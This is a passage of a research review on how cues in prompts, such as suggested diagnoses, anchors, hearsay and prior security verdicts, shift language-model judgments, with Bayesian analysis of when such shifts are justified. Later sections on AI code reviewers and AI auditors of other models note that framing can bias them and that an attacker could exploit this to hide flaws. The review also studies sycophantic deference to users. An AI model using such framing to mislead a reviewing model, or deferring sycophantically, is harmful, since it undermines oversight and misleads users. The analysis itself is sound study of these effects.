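The diagnosis the patient suggests explains only part of this. In a control condition, the patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, and the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations, more often than with most of the patients who named one. Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the close cases, usually to something the patient hadn't suggested. A study that records only a loss of accuracy would attribute all of these changes to the suggestion.

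Invented diseases provide a cleaner test, because no model would propose "Avernex syndrome" unless the patient mentioned it. Gemma 3 27B moved an invented disease to the top of its list in 50.0% of conversations. MedGemma, a version of the same model with further medical training, did so in 26.2%, Luna in 2.8% and Sonnet 5 in none. The strongest models thus almost never ranked an invented disease first, but they still adopted a plausible wrong suggestion in at least a tenth of cases.

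Models adopted a patient's suggested diagnosis most often, 43.0% of the time on average, when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had long dismissed. The averages ranged from 12.6% to 21.9% for the other three kinds of patient, who cited online research, feared a serious diagnosis or quoted another AI system.

### A doctor's list of possible diagnoses

A doctor's suggestion usually deserves more weight than a patient's, but it can also leave out the right answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models at various reasoning settings (21 variants in all) on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each variant listed possible diagnoses from the case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's list of diagnoses and proposed next steps. The prompt told it to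 do its own analysis.

When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain is probably copying. When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. GPT-5's fell by 10.4 points with reasoning turned off and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

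The clinician's incomplete list named other diagnoses without arguing against the correct one. Support theory predicts that this would lower the probability given to the correct diagnosis, similar to the drop among the Stanford doctors who saw a longer list of diagnoses. But the clinician's suggestions could also fill the model's limited list and leave no space for the correct diagnosis, without changing the probability the model assigns to it.

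Lopez and colleagues also had the clinician propose a plausible wrong diagnosis after the model had picked the correct one. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5 switched in 16.5% of runs when the clinician only asserted the diagnosis and 45.7% when the clinician gave reasons. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched more often after a bare assertion (73.9% of runs) than after an argument (42.9%). They suggest that Claude may treat an unexplained opinion as authoritative but examine an argument critically, although they didn't test this.

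### Earlier patients and distracting findings

A prompt can suggest a diagnosis without giving anyone's opinion. In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) gave ChatGPT the 42 cases from five earlier experiments on 265 medical residents. ChatGPT had to write its own diagnosis rather than choose from options.

One experiment added details that pointed to the wrong disease. For example, a patient with stomach cancer also smoked, took anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father with a stomach ulcer, all of which suggest an ulcer.

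| | Residents | ChatGPT with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No distracting details | 54% | 58% |
| Details at the end of the case | 44% | 34% |
| Details at the beginning | 39% | 25% |

Part of this loss is reasonable, because painkillers of this kind do cause ulcers and a doctor should consider an ulcer more likely after reading about them. The position of these details in the text gives no information about the diagnosis, yet GPT-4 lost another nine points and the residents five when the details were moved from the end to the beginning. The sample is too small to show that GPT-4 is more sensitive to order than people are.

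In two other experiments, the suggestion came before the cases. Residents first assessed either a diagnosis for another patient or a Wikipedia article about a disease, and then diagnosed patients with similar-looking but different illnesses. Their accuracy fell from 55% to 39% in the first experiment and from 70% to 56% in the second. GPT-4's accuracy stayed at 75% in the first and 50% in the second. Telling it to keep the earlier patients in mind made no difference.

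This seems to conflict with BiasMedQA, where the recency cue lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about five points. But that cue explicitly stated that the earlier patient had similar symptoms and that the model had chosen the wrong option as the diagnosis. Schmidt and colleagues' prompts included the earlier material without linking it to the current case. Similarly, memorising the word "horses" beforehand didn't change students' judgments about pets. However, Schmidt and colleagues' two experiments had only eight and four cases to diagnose, so they could easily have missed a five-point drop.

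In *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) also found little effect on GPT-4. Their benchmark simulates a consultation in which a doctor model questions a patient model and orders tests. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of the patients correctly, and adding a bias to either role lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average and by four at most. Mixtral 8x7B's accuracy fell from 37% to 29% when the doctor had a cognitive bias such as favouring a recent diagnosis.

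GPT-4's small drop is weak evidence that it resists suggestions. The benchmark creates each bias by instructing a model to act it out, and GPT-4 sometimes declined. It openly refused in 25 of the 215 conversations about gender bias. Many of the biases, such as distrusting a doctor because of their sexual orientation, also don't suggest any diagnosis.

### Anchoring on the model's own hypothesis

A hypothesis that the model itself introduces can also mislead it. *MTDiag* (2026) illustrates this with two conversations that both begin with a three-week headache. In one, the model's questions cover scalp tenderness, pain when chewing and loss of vision, and it correctly diagnoses giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. In the other, the model assumes a migraine or tension headache, and its questions cover stress, screen time, hydration and family history.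 The answers don't contradict this assumption, and the model diagnoses a tension headache.

Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, used simulated patients who could have several conditions at once. In one experiment, each patient had two equally severe conditions, and GPT-5.6 interviewed each patient twice. Each interview opened with findings from a different condition. GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose findings came first about twice as often as the other. Because each condition came first in one of the interviews, the difference can't be due to one being easier to recognise.

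The model did better when the opening gave it a reason to consider the second condition. In another experiment, the patient mentioned two more symptoms after the first complaint. GPT-5.6 found the second condition 37% of the time when these were symptoms of only the first condition, and 51% of the time when they were symptoms of both. It still named both conditions in only 32% of the interviews, up from 27%.

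GPT-5.6's errors came only partly from asking the wrong questions, since it also did poorly when it had the patient's full record. In the main benchmark's adult and child cases drawn from the DDXPlus dataset, it named exactly the right set of conditions for 10% of patients with two conditions when it had the record and 6% when it had to interview them. A simple statistical classifier could identify most of the sets correctly from the same records. Making the model continue to twenty questions didn't help much. It averaged 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions, and the extra questions mostly led it to add wrong diagnoses.

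Kesmen and colleagues show that this pattern can arise if a model treats diagnoses as mutually exclusive. If the model gives the first diagnosis 80%, it can give the second at most 20%, even when the evidence supports 90% for each. A patient can have both diseases, so the probabilities need not sum to 100%, and a total of exactly 100% would here be a sign of error rather than coherence.

Errors of this kind also appear when models investigate real specialist problems. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 complex blood cancer cases. The models had to request test results one at a time over three rounds and give a diagnosis after each round. When the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, the final diagnosis still wasn't fully right 65.6% of the time.

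Braitsch and colleagues call this anchoring, but the figure has a simpler explanation. A hard case or a weak model is likely to produce errors in both the first and last rounds. The standard for a correct diagnosis also rose each round. At first, a correct diagnosis might only have to name the disease, but by the last round it also had to specify the genetic subtype and the response to treatment. Half of the diagnoses that were correct in the first round were no longer fully correct in the last, mostly because the models didn't add this detail.

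The written reasoning of 17 of the models gives more direct evidence, with errors in 8.8% of 1,008 assessments. The most common were search satisficing (ending the search once one explanation fits), premature closure (accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly) and anchoring. The rate ranged from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. These rates are probably too low, because a model can ignore an alternative without showing this in its written reasoning. In the final round, the models obtained only 26% of the available results, down from 57% in the first two rounds.

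### How far the probability moves

A loss of accuracy is a poor measure of how much the model's probabilities shifted. Suppose a cue lowers the log-odds of the correct diagnosis against the suggested one by the same amount, b, in every case. The model's answer changes only if the correct diagnosis was ahead by less than b. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on both b and how many cases were close.

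If b is 2, for example, the probability of the correct diagnosis relative to the suggested one drops from 95% to 72%, and the model still answers correctly. A model that started at 95% in 98 of 100 cases would lose at most two points of accuracy, even though the cue had lowered nearly every probability by 23 points. o4-mini's average loss of 1.9 points is therefore consistent with a shift of this size or with almost no shift. For the same reason, the models that lose the most accuracy aren't necessarily the most suggestible.

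Manoranjan and colleagues come closest to measuring the shift, since they had models rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Every model abandoned diagnoses it had rated 5 less often than those it had rated lower, which is consistent with the finding that answers held with more certainty are more resistant to anchors. Even so, after mild disagreement that named no disease, MedGemma abandoned 26.7% of the diagnoses it had rated 5, and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 93.5%. Nearly all the leading diagnoses were rated 4 or 5, so the scale is too coarse to show how far confidence fell in the diagnoses the models kept.

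Token probabilities gave similar results for six of the models, but *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* points out that the probability of the next word is not the pre-test probability, the chance that the patient has the disease before any test results come in. In one experiment, Schmidt and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a percentage, but only for the earlier patients' diagnoses. They report only its accuracy on the later ones.

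*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) describes a suitable way to collect the missing data. For each case, the model divides 100% among a fixed list of 8 to 12 diagnoses and "other", which stays the same as the clinical evidence changes. No study seems to have used such a list to test the effect of a suggested diagnosis. Such a study would also keep the evidence the same and add only the patient's or doctor's guess. Because the list would already name every candidate, the change in the probabilities would measure the effect of somebody favouring one of them.

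## When a mention is evidence and when it is bias

When a model raises its probability of lupus from 20% to 45% because a doctor named the disease, it may be using evidence from someone who examined the patient, or it may just be reacting to the word. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how lupus came to be mentioned in the prompt, since either could produce a shift of that size.

### How far a mention should move the odds

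Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new information arrives, treats a mention like any other evidence:

odds after the mention = odds before it × P(mention | true) / P(mention | false).

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of lupus, which is odds of 1 to 9, and doctors are three times as likely to name lupus when the patient has it as when the patient doesn't. If a doctor names lupus, this likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. If the doctor drew the name from a hat, the chance of drawing lupus would be the same whether or not the patient had it, so the ratio would be 1 and the probability should stay at 10%.

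Applying the rule in reverse shows how informative a mention must be to justify a given shift. Moving from 20% to 45% multiplies the odds by about 3.3, so that shift is right only if doctors are about 3.3 times as likely to name lupus for patients who have it as for patients who don't.

Both probabilities in the ratio are conditional on the rest of the prompt. If the doctor thought of lupus only because of the rash, and the prompt already describes the rash, the question adds no evidence and should not change the model's probability. The question should carry some weight if the doctor has also seen a blood test that the prompt leaves out. The prompt could be identical in both cases, so a model often has to infer what the person asking knows.

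A track record makes the ratio easier to calculate. If a source picks one of k options, is right with probability p and spreads its mistakes evenly over the others, its choice has a likelihood ratio of p(k − 1) / (1 − p). With ten options, a source that is right half the time has a ratio of 9. But if the source picks the same tempting option whenever it is wrong, its choice of that option has a ratio of only p / (1 − p), which is 1 for a source that is right half the time.

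### Why some of the shift may be reasonable

Wang and Stengel-Eskin think a mention can deserve some weight because people seldom raise a possibility for no reason. The argument is strongest when the model has little other information, as with the commodities Bose invented, where the anchor was all it had.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that when models defer to a user's false belief, they are updating in the ordinary way but giving the user's word too much weight. They took exam questions that two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) had answered correctly, and added a claim in favour of a tempting wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better track record, and they followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. It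 made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which counts against the idea that models agree in order to please.

These results show that the models respond to evidence in the right direction, but not that they respond by the right amount. In another test, half of the suggestions were correct. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's suggestions and 98% of those from credible sources, so it must have accepted at least 96% of the credible sources' wrong answers. Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%, so it must have rejected at least 46% of the credible sources' correct answers. The models could differ partly because Opus 5 was more confident in its first answers, in which case it should change them less.

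Shapira and colleagues also found signs that the two kinds of updating depend on some of the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. To reduce deference to users, they set 1,000 selected weights to zero in two small open models. The models then also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources.

These experiments mostly count changed answers, but Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured probabilities. Models judged how likely a statement about an everyday scene was, before and after reading an added sentence that supported or undermined it. The added sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" (fact) or "Someone said that" (hearsay). It moved GPT-6.1 Sol's probability in the expected direction by 25.3 points as fact and 19.9 points as hearsay. Claude Sonnet 5.5's shift fell from 22 points for fact to about 19 for hearsay, and gpt-oss-120b's fell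 by less than one point.

A discount for hearsay is sensible, and a rough calculation gives its size. If the statement's probability would stay near its starting value should the speaker be wrong, then

shift from hearsay ≈ P(speaker is right) × shift from fact.

On average, GPT-6.1 Sol behaved as if an anonymous speaker is right 79% of the time. That average seems defensible, but with hearsay the model kept 90% of the shift from supporting sentences and only 67% of the shift from undermining ones. One level of trust can't explain both figures, unless the undermining sentences were less believable. Hearsay also moved the model's answer in the wrong direction more often (11.7%, compared with 9.2%), which simply discounting the sentences wouldn't cause. Jhang makes no claim about how large the shifts should be, because the dataset records only their direction.

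### Where that defence fails

In Owusu and Feldman's experiments, a slot machine's number moved a model's answer more when the model was less certain. Under Bayes' rule, an informative number should have this effect, but a random one should have none. Owusu and colleagues therefore regard anchoring as a failure of robustness and not just of factual knowledge. The number could be defended as a possible hint, since people rarely describe a slot machine for no reason, but this defense is much weaker when the prompt describes the number as random and unrelated to the question.

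When the same questioner mentions every rival claim, the mentions can't justify raising the probability of all of them. If three possible birth years start out equally likely, and a questioner names the true year half the time and each wrong year a quarter of the time, the named year should rise to 50% and the other two should fall to 25% each. A model that answers 50% for whichever year is named does well with such questioners. But a researcher who asks about all three years in turn would name each of them whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the right answer is 33% every time. A single prompt can look the same from either questioner, so answers that add up to 150% across the three years could come from a habit that serves ordinary users well.

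No such habit can justify the highest totals. GPT-4.1 gave a probability of 100% to eight of the ten possible lengths of a mufti's term in office. Raising the probability of one of ten equally likely numbers from 10% to even 99% requires a likelihood ratio of 891, and it's hard to see how asking about a number could be such strong evidence for it.

Even a justified shift can mislead the person who caused it. Suppose a doctor has a hunch with a likelihood ratio of 3, which has already raised the doctor's probability for a diagnosis from 10% to 25%. The doctor includes the hunch in the prompt, and the model also answers 25%. If the doctor treats this answer as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by 3 again, the result is 50%, although nobody has learned anything new. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses a similar error, in which a chatbot picks examples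 that fit the user's belief and the user mistakes them for a fair sample. Even a user who follows Bayes' rule then becomes more confident.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (*BASIL*, 2025) try to separate evidence from deference by comparing three prompts. One contains no opinion, one attributes an opinion to an unnamed third party, and one attributes the same opinion to the user. If the model shifts further toward the opinion when it is the user's than when it is the third party's, they treat the difference as sycophancy. This assumes that the user knows no more than the third party, which may be wrong when the question is about the user's own life.

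They also check each update against the model's own figures. The model gives a prior P(X) and says how likely some evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. Its probability for X after seeing E should then be

P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)].

Suppose a model's prior for hypothesis X is 40%, and it considers evidence E twice as likely if X is true as if X is false (these figures are invented). It should answer 57%. If it answers 50% when it sees only the evidence, and a user's opinion pushes it to 57%, the final answer looks rational. Atwell and colleagues describe this as being right for the wrong reason. When a model updates too little, a user's opinion can reduce its measured error without improving its reasoning.

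### The same number from a random and a reliable source

A model that treats mentions as evidence should follow a number from a reliable source and ignore the same number from a random one. Jhang tested this in a preregistered study of six configurations, each a model with particular settings. The 50 questions asked for factual quantities, and 30 came from Huang and colleagues' SynAnchors dataset. The anchor, the number mentioned in the prompt, was always wrong, and the prompt attributed it either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source.

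The table gives the average anchoring index for single direct answers, with 95% intervals.

| Configuration | Random number | Reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.16 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
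| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.94 to 0.98) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.23 to 2.23) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 ignored the random number but moved almost halfway toward the one from a reliable source, as if they gave it about as much weight as their own estimates.

That may still be too much trust. GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer 80% of the trial questions. If the main questions were similar, copying the reference figure only on questions it couldn't answer would give an index of about 0.2. Its index of 0.43 suggests that it also shifted toward the reference figure on questions it could answer.

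Qwen3-8B's interval includes zero, even though its average of 0.95 would mean almost complete copying of a random number. A few extreme answers can dominate this average. If one question's high-anchor and low-anchor answers differ by a factor of a million, that question alone adds 0.34 to the average over 50 questions. The gpt-oss-120b result has the same problem. The data are compatible with anything from near-total copying to an equally strong move away from the anchor, even though the model's average of 0.04 is close to Sonnet 5.5's 0.02.

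### Outcomes disclosed before a forecast

A prompt can also mention a hypothesis by revealing that it came true. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of situations and possible results, such as a drought followed by "The crops perished". At least 25 people rated how likely each result was. Jhang used 90 of the situations, with two possible results for each, to test for hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it.

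The models first gave an ordinary forecast. In separate prompts, they were told the outcome and estimated how likely it had been beforehand, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside. In another version, they were told the outcome and answered the original question, for which the right answer was now 100%.

| Configuration | Shift in forecast, told to set outcome aside | Shift without that instruction | Answer to the original question |
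|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 points | +46.0 points | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 points | +0.8 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −1.9 points | +9.0 points | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −4.0 points | −3.1 points | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 points | +49.6 points | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 points | +46.4 points | 94% |

With the instruction, none of the six configurations showed the expected upward shift. The four from OpenAI's GPT-6.1, Anthropic and Google shifted slightly downward, which could be overcorrection, although Jhang doesn't identify a cause. A small upward shift might have been reasonable, since learning that a drought killed the crops is some evidence that droughts tend to kill crops.

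The huge shifts without the instruction may be due to how the models interpreted the question. GPT-6.1 Sol may have taken it to be about what happened, while Sonnet 5.5 seems to have treated it as a forecast. The last column fits this reading, since Sonnet 5.5 gave an average of only 75% to results that the prompt had reported as fact, which is too low given conclusive evidence.

### Random labels and informed advice

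Jhang's last comparison used 32 everyday decisions with two options, such as choosing between software settings. The models gave the probability that one option was better for the person deciding. Some prompts labelled one option as the status quo or the preselected default, and stated that the label was assigned at random and that switching cost nothing. Others reported that an independent adviser had reviewed the person's circumstances and recommended one option.

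Moving the status quo label from one option to the other changed the average probability by between −1.6 and 0.6 points, depending on the configuration. Moving the default label changed it by between −1.4 and 1.5 points. The study did not confirm an effect of either label. Moving the adviser's recommendation changed the probability by 50 to 72 points.

GPT-6.1 Sol gave the option a probability of about 51% without advice, and the recommendation made a difference of 50 points. This is roughly what Bayes' rule gives for an adviser who is right three times out of four. The prompts didn't include the adviser's track record, so we can't tell whether that much trust is justified. The tiny effects of labels don't extend to ordinary defaults, which can carry information because somebody usually chose them for a reason.

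A nonsignificant result does not show that there is no effect, because the data may be consistent both with zero and with an effect large enough to matter. For gpt-oss-120b, the interval for the default label runs from −3.2 to 6.6 points, which includes the 5 points that Jhang set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the whole interval would have to lie between −5 and 5.

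GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini configurations gave identical answers on all 32 decisions regardless of which option was the default. This is good evidence that the average effect on such decisions is negligible, but a sample of 32 could still have missed an effect on up to about 9% of them. For the status quo label, some answers could also have risen while others fell, leaving an average near zero. Some gaps reflect tests that were never run. After trial runs, Jhang kept only 45 of the planned tests across the six configurations and none for Qwen3-8B, whose figures are purely descriptive.

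### A market price as a starting point

Sometimes the person writing a prompt includes a number because they want it to influence the answer. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 the prices of 856 contracts from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. Each contract paid out if a company used a particular word on its next earnings call. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 45 cents implies a probability of about 45%. Traders lose money when they are wrong, so the price should contain real information.

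Market-Conditioned Prompting instructs the model to treat the price as a prior and revise it using recent news and the transcript of the company's previous call. The comparison prompt simply listed the price among the other information. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Forecast | Brier score | Correct yes/no predictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without news, transcript or price | 0.264 | 63.1% |
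| With news and transcript | 0.199 | 70.1% |
| With news, transcript and price as plain text | 0.167 | 74.4% |
| Market-Conditioned Prompting | 0.147 | 78.2% |
| Market price alone | 0.140 | 79.8% |
| 70% market price, 30% Market-Conditioned Prompting | 0.139 | 80.3% |

Adding the price improved the forecasts, and explaining how to use it improved them further. Moving toward the price made the model more accurate because the number came from people with relevant knowledge and was not generated at random. An experimenter who saw only the movement might have called it anchoring.

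Even so, GPT-5.1 didn't beat the price it started from. The mixture in the last row amounts to keeping only 30% of each revision the model made to the price. The three lowest Brier scores imply that the full revisions were typically about 12 percentage points. They made the forecasts worse on average, while the reduced revisions made them slightly better. The gain of 0.001 over the market is small enough that it might not carry over to other contracts. On these markets, GPT-5.1 moved too far from the number in its prompt.

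## Reviewing code and auditing models when a fault has been suggested

An AI reviewer usually sees more than the code or model output it has to review. Tools that check proposed code changes often show the model the author's description of the change and the results of earlier scans. A model that judges whether another AI system misbehaved may get a red-team report, in which testers who tried to make the system misbehave name the behaviour they suspect. The wording of the task can also imply a fault, since "find the security violations in this code" suggests that there are some.

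In *CART* (2026), a red-teaming system for language models, one AI reviewer has to evaluate a response independently and then check another AI judge's verdict on it. But the reviewer's prompt includes the failure that the testers expected and the first judge's full verdict, so agreement between the two may partly result from the prompt.

Most experiments on such prompts use computer code, and they record yes-or-no verdicts rather than probabilities.

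### The same code with different introductions

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 sound counterparts. The models had to say whether each function was vulnerable, where the flaw was and, in at most ten words, what it was. The code stayed the same, but the sentence introducing it came in a reassuring or an alarming version:

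- author: a principal security engineer who had worked at Google's Project Zero, or a newly hired junior developer
- task: verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines, or identify potential violations of them
- prior verdict: an automated security analysis had marked the code SAFE, or had marked it VULNERABLE

The table shows the changes, in percentage points, when the alarming version replaced the reassuring one. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound functions that it flags.

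| Model | Prior verdict: recall | Prior verdict: false positives | Task: recall | Task: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +40.9 | +44.6 | +29.7 | +25.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 | +16.9 | +23.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +27.7 | +24.4 | +30.4 | +30.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25.4 | +20.3 | +22.0 | +19.7 |
| LLaMA 4 | +9.2 | +9.3 | +15.0 | +10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +5.3 | +5.6 | +7.6 |
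| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 | +11.5 | +13.8 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9.4 | −13.5 | +26.0 | +15.3 |

Six models flagged more code, both vulnerable and sound, when the prompt gave a prior verdict of VULNERABLE than when it gave a verdict of SAFE. GPT 5.2 shifted in the opposite direction, with recall nine points lower after VULNERABLE than with a neutral prompt and almost unchanged after SAFE. Mistral also shifted in the opposite direction, but only when the verdict was explicit. When the prompt instead said the code had failed its pre-merge security checks, Mistral's recall was 21.6 points higher than when it said the code had passed.

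The wording of the task moved all eight models in the same direction. Asking for violations raised recall by 16.1 points on average compared with the neutral prompt, and asking the model to verify compliance lowered it by 3.5. However, as Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge, these are different tasks. A model asked for "potential violations" could reasonably report a bad practice that isn't a vulnerability.

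Changing the stated author of the code had less consistent effects. LLaMA 3.3's recall was 17.6 points higher when the prompt named a junior developer than when it named a security engineer. Claude's recall changed by less than a point because opposite changes nearly cancelled out. It flagged 12 vulnerable functions only with the junior developer as the stated author and 15 others only with the engineer.

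An explicit prior verdict moved recall by about 20 points for flaws that require careful reasoning, such as a possible division by zero, and by 13 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Models already caught most of the recognisable flaws with the neutral prompt, so fewer of their judgments on those flaws were close enough to change.

Shahriar and colleagues end with a demonstration that an attacker could exploit these effects to hide flaws that a model would otherwise catch.

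### Flagging more or seeing better

An alarming introduction can raise recall in two ways. The model might examine the code more closely and find flaws it would have missed, in which case false positives shouldn't rise. Or it might flag all code more readily without getting better at telling vulnerable code from sound code, which is called a threshold shift.

The results look like threshold shifts. Across 48 combinations of model and wording, each extra point of recall came with about one extra point of false positives, and the correlation between the two changes was 0.97. Precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, stayed between about 49% and 55% in most conditions. Flagging at random would give 50%, because half the functions were vulnerable.

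A standard measure called d′ (d-prime) separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from the readiness to flag:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate),

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell vulnerable code from sound code. In the simplest version of the theory, a pure threshold shift changes recall and false positives but leaves d′ the same. The values of d′ below follow from the rates in the paper's appendix.

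| Model | Prior verdict | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | SAFE | 28.3% | 23.0% | 55% | 0.16 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | VULNERABLE | 69.2% | 67.6% | 51% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SAFE | 61.2% | 51.3% | 54% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | VULNERABLE | 89.2% | 83.7% | 52% | 0.26 |
| GPT 5.2 | SAFE | 90.3% | 88.5% | 51% | 0.10 |
| GPT 5.2 | VULNERABLE | 81.1% | 77.7% | 51% | 0.12 |

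Claude caught far more vulnerable functions after the alarming verdict, but its d′ barely changed. LLaMA 3.3's d′ fell from 0.16 to 0.05, a difference within sampling error.

These values are also very low. Given a pair of functions, a reviewer with a d′ of 0.25 would pick the vulnerable one only about 57% of the time. When a model can hardly tell the two kinds of function apart, recall and false positives have to rise and fall almost together, whatever causes the change, so the 0.97 correlation is less striking than it looks. It is good evidence that the alarming wording didn't make these models much better at the task, but weaker evidence about the wording's effect on tasks that models do well.

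### Probability or the bar for flagging

A yes-or-no verdict can change because the model's probability changed or because it set a different bar for saying yes. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed flaw, a reviewer that wants to minimise the expected cost should flag code when

P(vulnerable) > F / (F + M).

The probability threshold for reporting a flaw is 10% if missing one is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two errors are equally bad.

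In another prompt, Shahriar and colleagues included the statement that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays from false alarms. This lowered recall by 25 points on average compared with the neutral prompt. A model could respond this way by requiring stronger evidence before reporting a flaw, even if the probability it assigns to a flaw stays the same. A prior verdict contains no information about the consequences of errors, so it seems more likely to change that probability, but the model's verdicts alone can't confirm this.

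Shahriar and colleagues consider whether the models were just using the extra context sensibly. They argue that a warning might justify a closer look, but a model that looked more closely at sound code would find no faults, so false positives shouldn't rise.

That argument isn't quite right. Suppose a scanner marks vulnerable code VULNERABLE more often than sound code. A reviewer that follows Bayes' rule should then assign every function with that mark a higher probability of being vulnerable, including the sound ones marked by mistake. Some of those will exceed the threshold for being classified as vulnerable, so false positives will rise. In the experiment, the marks carried no information because every function appeared once with each mark, but a model could not infer this from a single prompt.

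The flaws that the models named are better evidence of a problem. Shahriar and colleagues looked at nine vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 had called safe with the neutral prompt and with the junior developer as author, but vulnerable with the security engineer as author. GPT named the real flaw in two of them, was partly right about two more, and gave a wrong explanation for the other five. One function could crash if its input contained duplicate names, but GPT reported a dangling pointer that didn't exist.

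All nine count as successes in the recall figure because the verdict was "vulnerable" each time, so the gains in recall overstate how many flaws the models found. Nine cases are too few to say by how much, and the ten-word limit may have made the explanations worse. But GPT-4o did something similar with student essays, where it invented errors to match the number in the prompt.

### A thousand files with twenty flaws

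Half of the functions in the experiment were vulnerable. Vulnerable code is much rarer in ordinary use, so a rise in the false-positive rate affects far more files than an equal rise in recall.

Suppose a company has 1,000 files, of which 20 are vulnerable, and a model reviews them with the same recall and false-positive rate as in the experiment.

| Model | Prior verdict on every file | Vulnerable files flagged | Sound files flagged | Precision |
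|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | SAFE | 6 of 20 | 225 of 980 | 2.4% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | VULNERABLE | 14 of 20 | 662 of 980 | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SAFE | 12 of 20 | 502 of 980 | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | VULNERABLE | 18 of 20 | 820 of 980 | 2.1% |

With the alarming verdict, LLaMA 3.3 catches eight more vulnerable files but raises 437 more false alarms, or about 53 for each extra flaw. If an engineer needs ten minutes to clear a file, clearing the extra false alarms would take about 73 hours. Claude raises about 57 more false alarms for each extra flaw. Picking files at random would give a precision of 2%, so none of the four reviews does much better than chance.

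The numbers would probably be less extreme in practice, because the sound functions in the experiment are mostly repaired versions of the vulnerable ones, which makes them harder to recognise as sound than ordinary code. A real scanner would also mark only some files as vulnerable. But the same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare, and serious misbehaviour by an AI system is presumably rarer than one case in fifty.

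### Claims that the model can check

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested suggestions that, unlike a verdict of VULNERABLE, show the model where to look, such as a note that the code never checks whether an array index is negative. They wrote a program that analyses C and C++ functions and produces such notes, then falsified some of them. A false assurance was a note that a vulnerable function contained the check it was missing, and a false alarm was a note that a repaired function lacked a check it had. The model could detect either by reading the code.

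The researchers compared each false note with true notes about the same operations. The model deepseek-chat caught 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. But it cleared 67% of the repaired functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms, so the false alarms made it more accurate on these.

Liu and Gao repeated the comparison with other models, eleven configurations in all. False assurances significantly lowered detection in five of them, by 11 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any. To compare the two effects, they calculated

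A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)].

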